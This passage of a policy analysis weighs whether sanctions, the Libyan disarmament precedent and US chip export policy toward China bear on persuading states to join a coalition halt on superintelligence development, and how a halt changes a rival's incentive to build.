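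Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier version of the same data, in which Hufbauer and his co-authors had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of them. He thought force had settled 18 of the others, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had conceded. Six, in his view, were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

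Much of their disagreement is about whether to give sanctions any credit when force was also involved. Pape's strict count is the right one for judging whether sanctions can replace force. But MIRI's draft keeps force in reserve, so some of the cases he excluded are relevant to it.

Neither count measures delay. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which try to change a government's policy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to hold back a rival's military. Denying a state chips can work as an embargo even if it almost certainly won't make the state join. It looks less promising as a means of persuasion. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but about 20 percent for most targeted ones, including those aimed at a single sector.

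Threatened sanctions succeed somewhat more often than imposed ones. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, record 567 cases that never went beyond a threat. In 262 of them, or 46 percent, the target gave way or negotiated a settlement. The same happened in 314 of 845 cases of imposed sanctions, or 37 percent. The gap fits Miller's argument that the states most afraid of sanctions give in before anyone imposes them.

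Almost half of these cases are trade disputes, though, in which a government might have to change a tariff but not give up a technology it considers decisive. When negotiated settlements are not counted as successes, joint sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time and sanctions by one country 31 percent. This favors acting as a coalition, though governments may find it easier to unite behind demands that the target was likely to accept anyway. Pauly cites counts of American threats in which between 18 and 31 percent succeeded.

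### Libya's bargain and its end

Libya is the best-known case of a state giving up weapons programs in exchange for relief from pressure. Muammar Qaddafi's government had bought centrifuge equipment from A. Q. Khan's network. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence about a deal. On December 19, Libya announced that it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programs under inspection.

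Many people credited Qaddafi's decision to disarm to the invasion of Iraq, which had made the American threat credible. Pauly thinks the invasion also made Qaddafi more afraid that his enemies would attack once he had disarmed. He asked for more assurances after the invasion, and again after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The Americans and British excluded people who might derail the talks. They also showed the Libyans some of what they knew about the Khan network, so that a confession would reveal little new. Qaddafi repeatedly asked for a promise that Washington would not press for regime change, and Cebul and colleagues report that he got one before he dismantled anything.

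The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004. In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The UN had already ended its own sanctions in September 2003, under a separate settlement over the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya got most of what it had bargained for, though Qaddafi later complained that the rewards were too small. He had also given up very little. Much of the centrifuge equipment was still in crates, and Libya's scientists had little prospect of getting it to work, so B in the model was close to zero.

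In March 2011, during an uprising against Qaddafi, the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. American, British and other NATO aircraft helped the rebels, who killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West.

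It is hard to find a decision that the lesson of Libya changed. North Korea had already tested two nuclear bombs when Qaddafi died in 2011, so Libya was a new argument for a policy it already had. Libya probably made other governments trust American assurances less, but Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, less than four years after Qaddafi's death.

The bargain failed when NATO attacked Libya over Qaddafi's treatment of the rebels, not over any weapons he had secretly kept. That is awkward for a halt coalition, which could keep every promise it made about AI and still fight one of its members over something else. China's leaders would surely think of Taiwan, and ask whether they would regret having given up their most advanced AI if a war began there.

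### The chips Beijing turned away

The model assumes that a state still wants what the coalition has been withholding, which may stop being true after a few years. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review studies in which the damage to trade, investment and growth often outlasts the sanctions. They also cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised Iran's output in some farming sectors by up to 30 percent. Producers in those sectors, like Huawei's suppliers in China, have an interest in keeping foreign rivals out.

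China has had a chance to buy some chips it was previously denied. Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20 there in 2025, then announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*. It later approved the stronger H200 as well. But Beijing told companies to avoid American chips and held up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had some American licenses.

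Poor terms are a good explanation for the cool response to the H20. The chip was deliberately weakened, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said publicly that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators also questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip. But poor terms explain much less about the response to the H200, which does about twice as much arithmetic as Huawei's newest chip.

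Beijing could also have been bargaining. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. That request fits a government that cares more about making chips than buying them, since memory is what Huawei lacks most. Beijing could also easily release a held shipment if the United States offered something better.

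The remaining possibility is that years of being denied access have left Beijing with a lasting preference for self-reliance. Fear of another cutoff can't be the whole reason, because chips already delivered would keep working after one. A government that feared only a cutoff would have let the 600,000 chips in and asked for more, as Chinese companies stockpiled memory in 2024. Beijing's refusal makes more sense if it is putting its chip industry ahead of its AI companies, as its rules on domestic suppliers also suggest.

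China's companies don't seem to share this preference. They were still buying mostly from Nvidia in 2025, and Kok and colleagues report that firms were scrambling for computing power abroad even before the November 2026 rule. Self-reliance is therefore more a government policy than a preference among buyers, and the government could drop it for a good enough offer. Nobody has tested this yet. Washington made its offers without promising that they would last, and it soon tightened other controls with the November rule.

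This makes the chip access in MIRI's draft less attractive to China than it first appears. Supervised chips might appeal to Alibaba and Tencent but worry officials who have spent years trying to escape dependence on foreign suppliers. An offer that let China keep its own chip industry, under inspection, would probably be worth more to Beijing, but it would also leave China better able to break out of the agreement later.

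### When the coalition has stopped too

B also depends on whether the coalition is still building. In a race, a state builds partly to get superintelligence first and partly to keep a rival from doing so. Suppose building raises its chance of being first by 10 percentage points, all at the rival's expense. If winning is worth 20 and losing is worth −20, building is worth 4 before expenses. Once the rival has verifiably stopped, the outside state no longer has to fear losing, but it also has nobody ahead of it. Its chance of eventual success might then be 40 percent, which would make building worth 8.

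A halt can therefore make building more tempting, even for a state that fully believes the coalition's offer. In this example, the halt makes building less tempting only if the outside state's chance of success stays below 20 percent. Denying the state chips would help keep that chance low, and so would the absence of leading models to copy. Pressure is thus more useful after the coalition has stopped than during a race, because it has to offset the added appeal of building when the coalition is not competing.

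These calculations assume that the outside state wants superintelligence. Its leaders may not want it if they think they would lose control of it, and the coalition's own restraint might help persuade them of that danger.

The coalition could also promise to stay stopped as long as the outside state does and threaten to restart if that state races, which is leverage Washington doesn't have now. The threat would bring back the fear of losing, but only for a state that chose to build. It would be believable only if members kept enough chips and researchers to restart quickly, but these would also give the outside state a reason to doubt that the halt would last.
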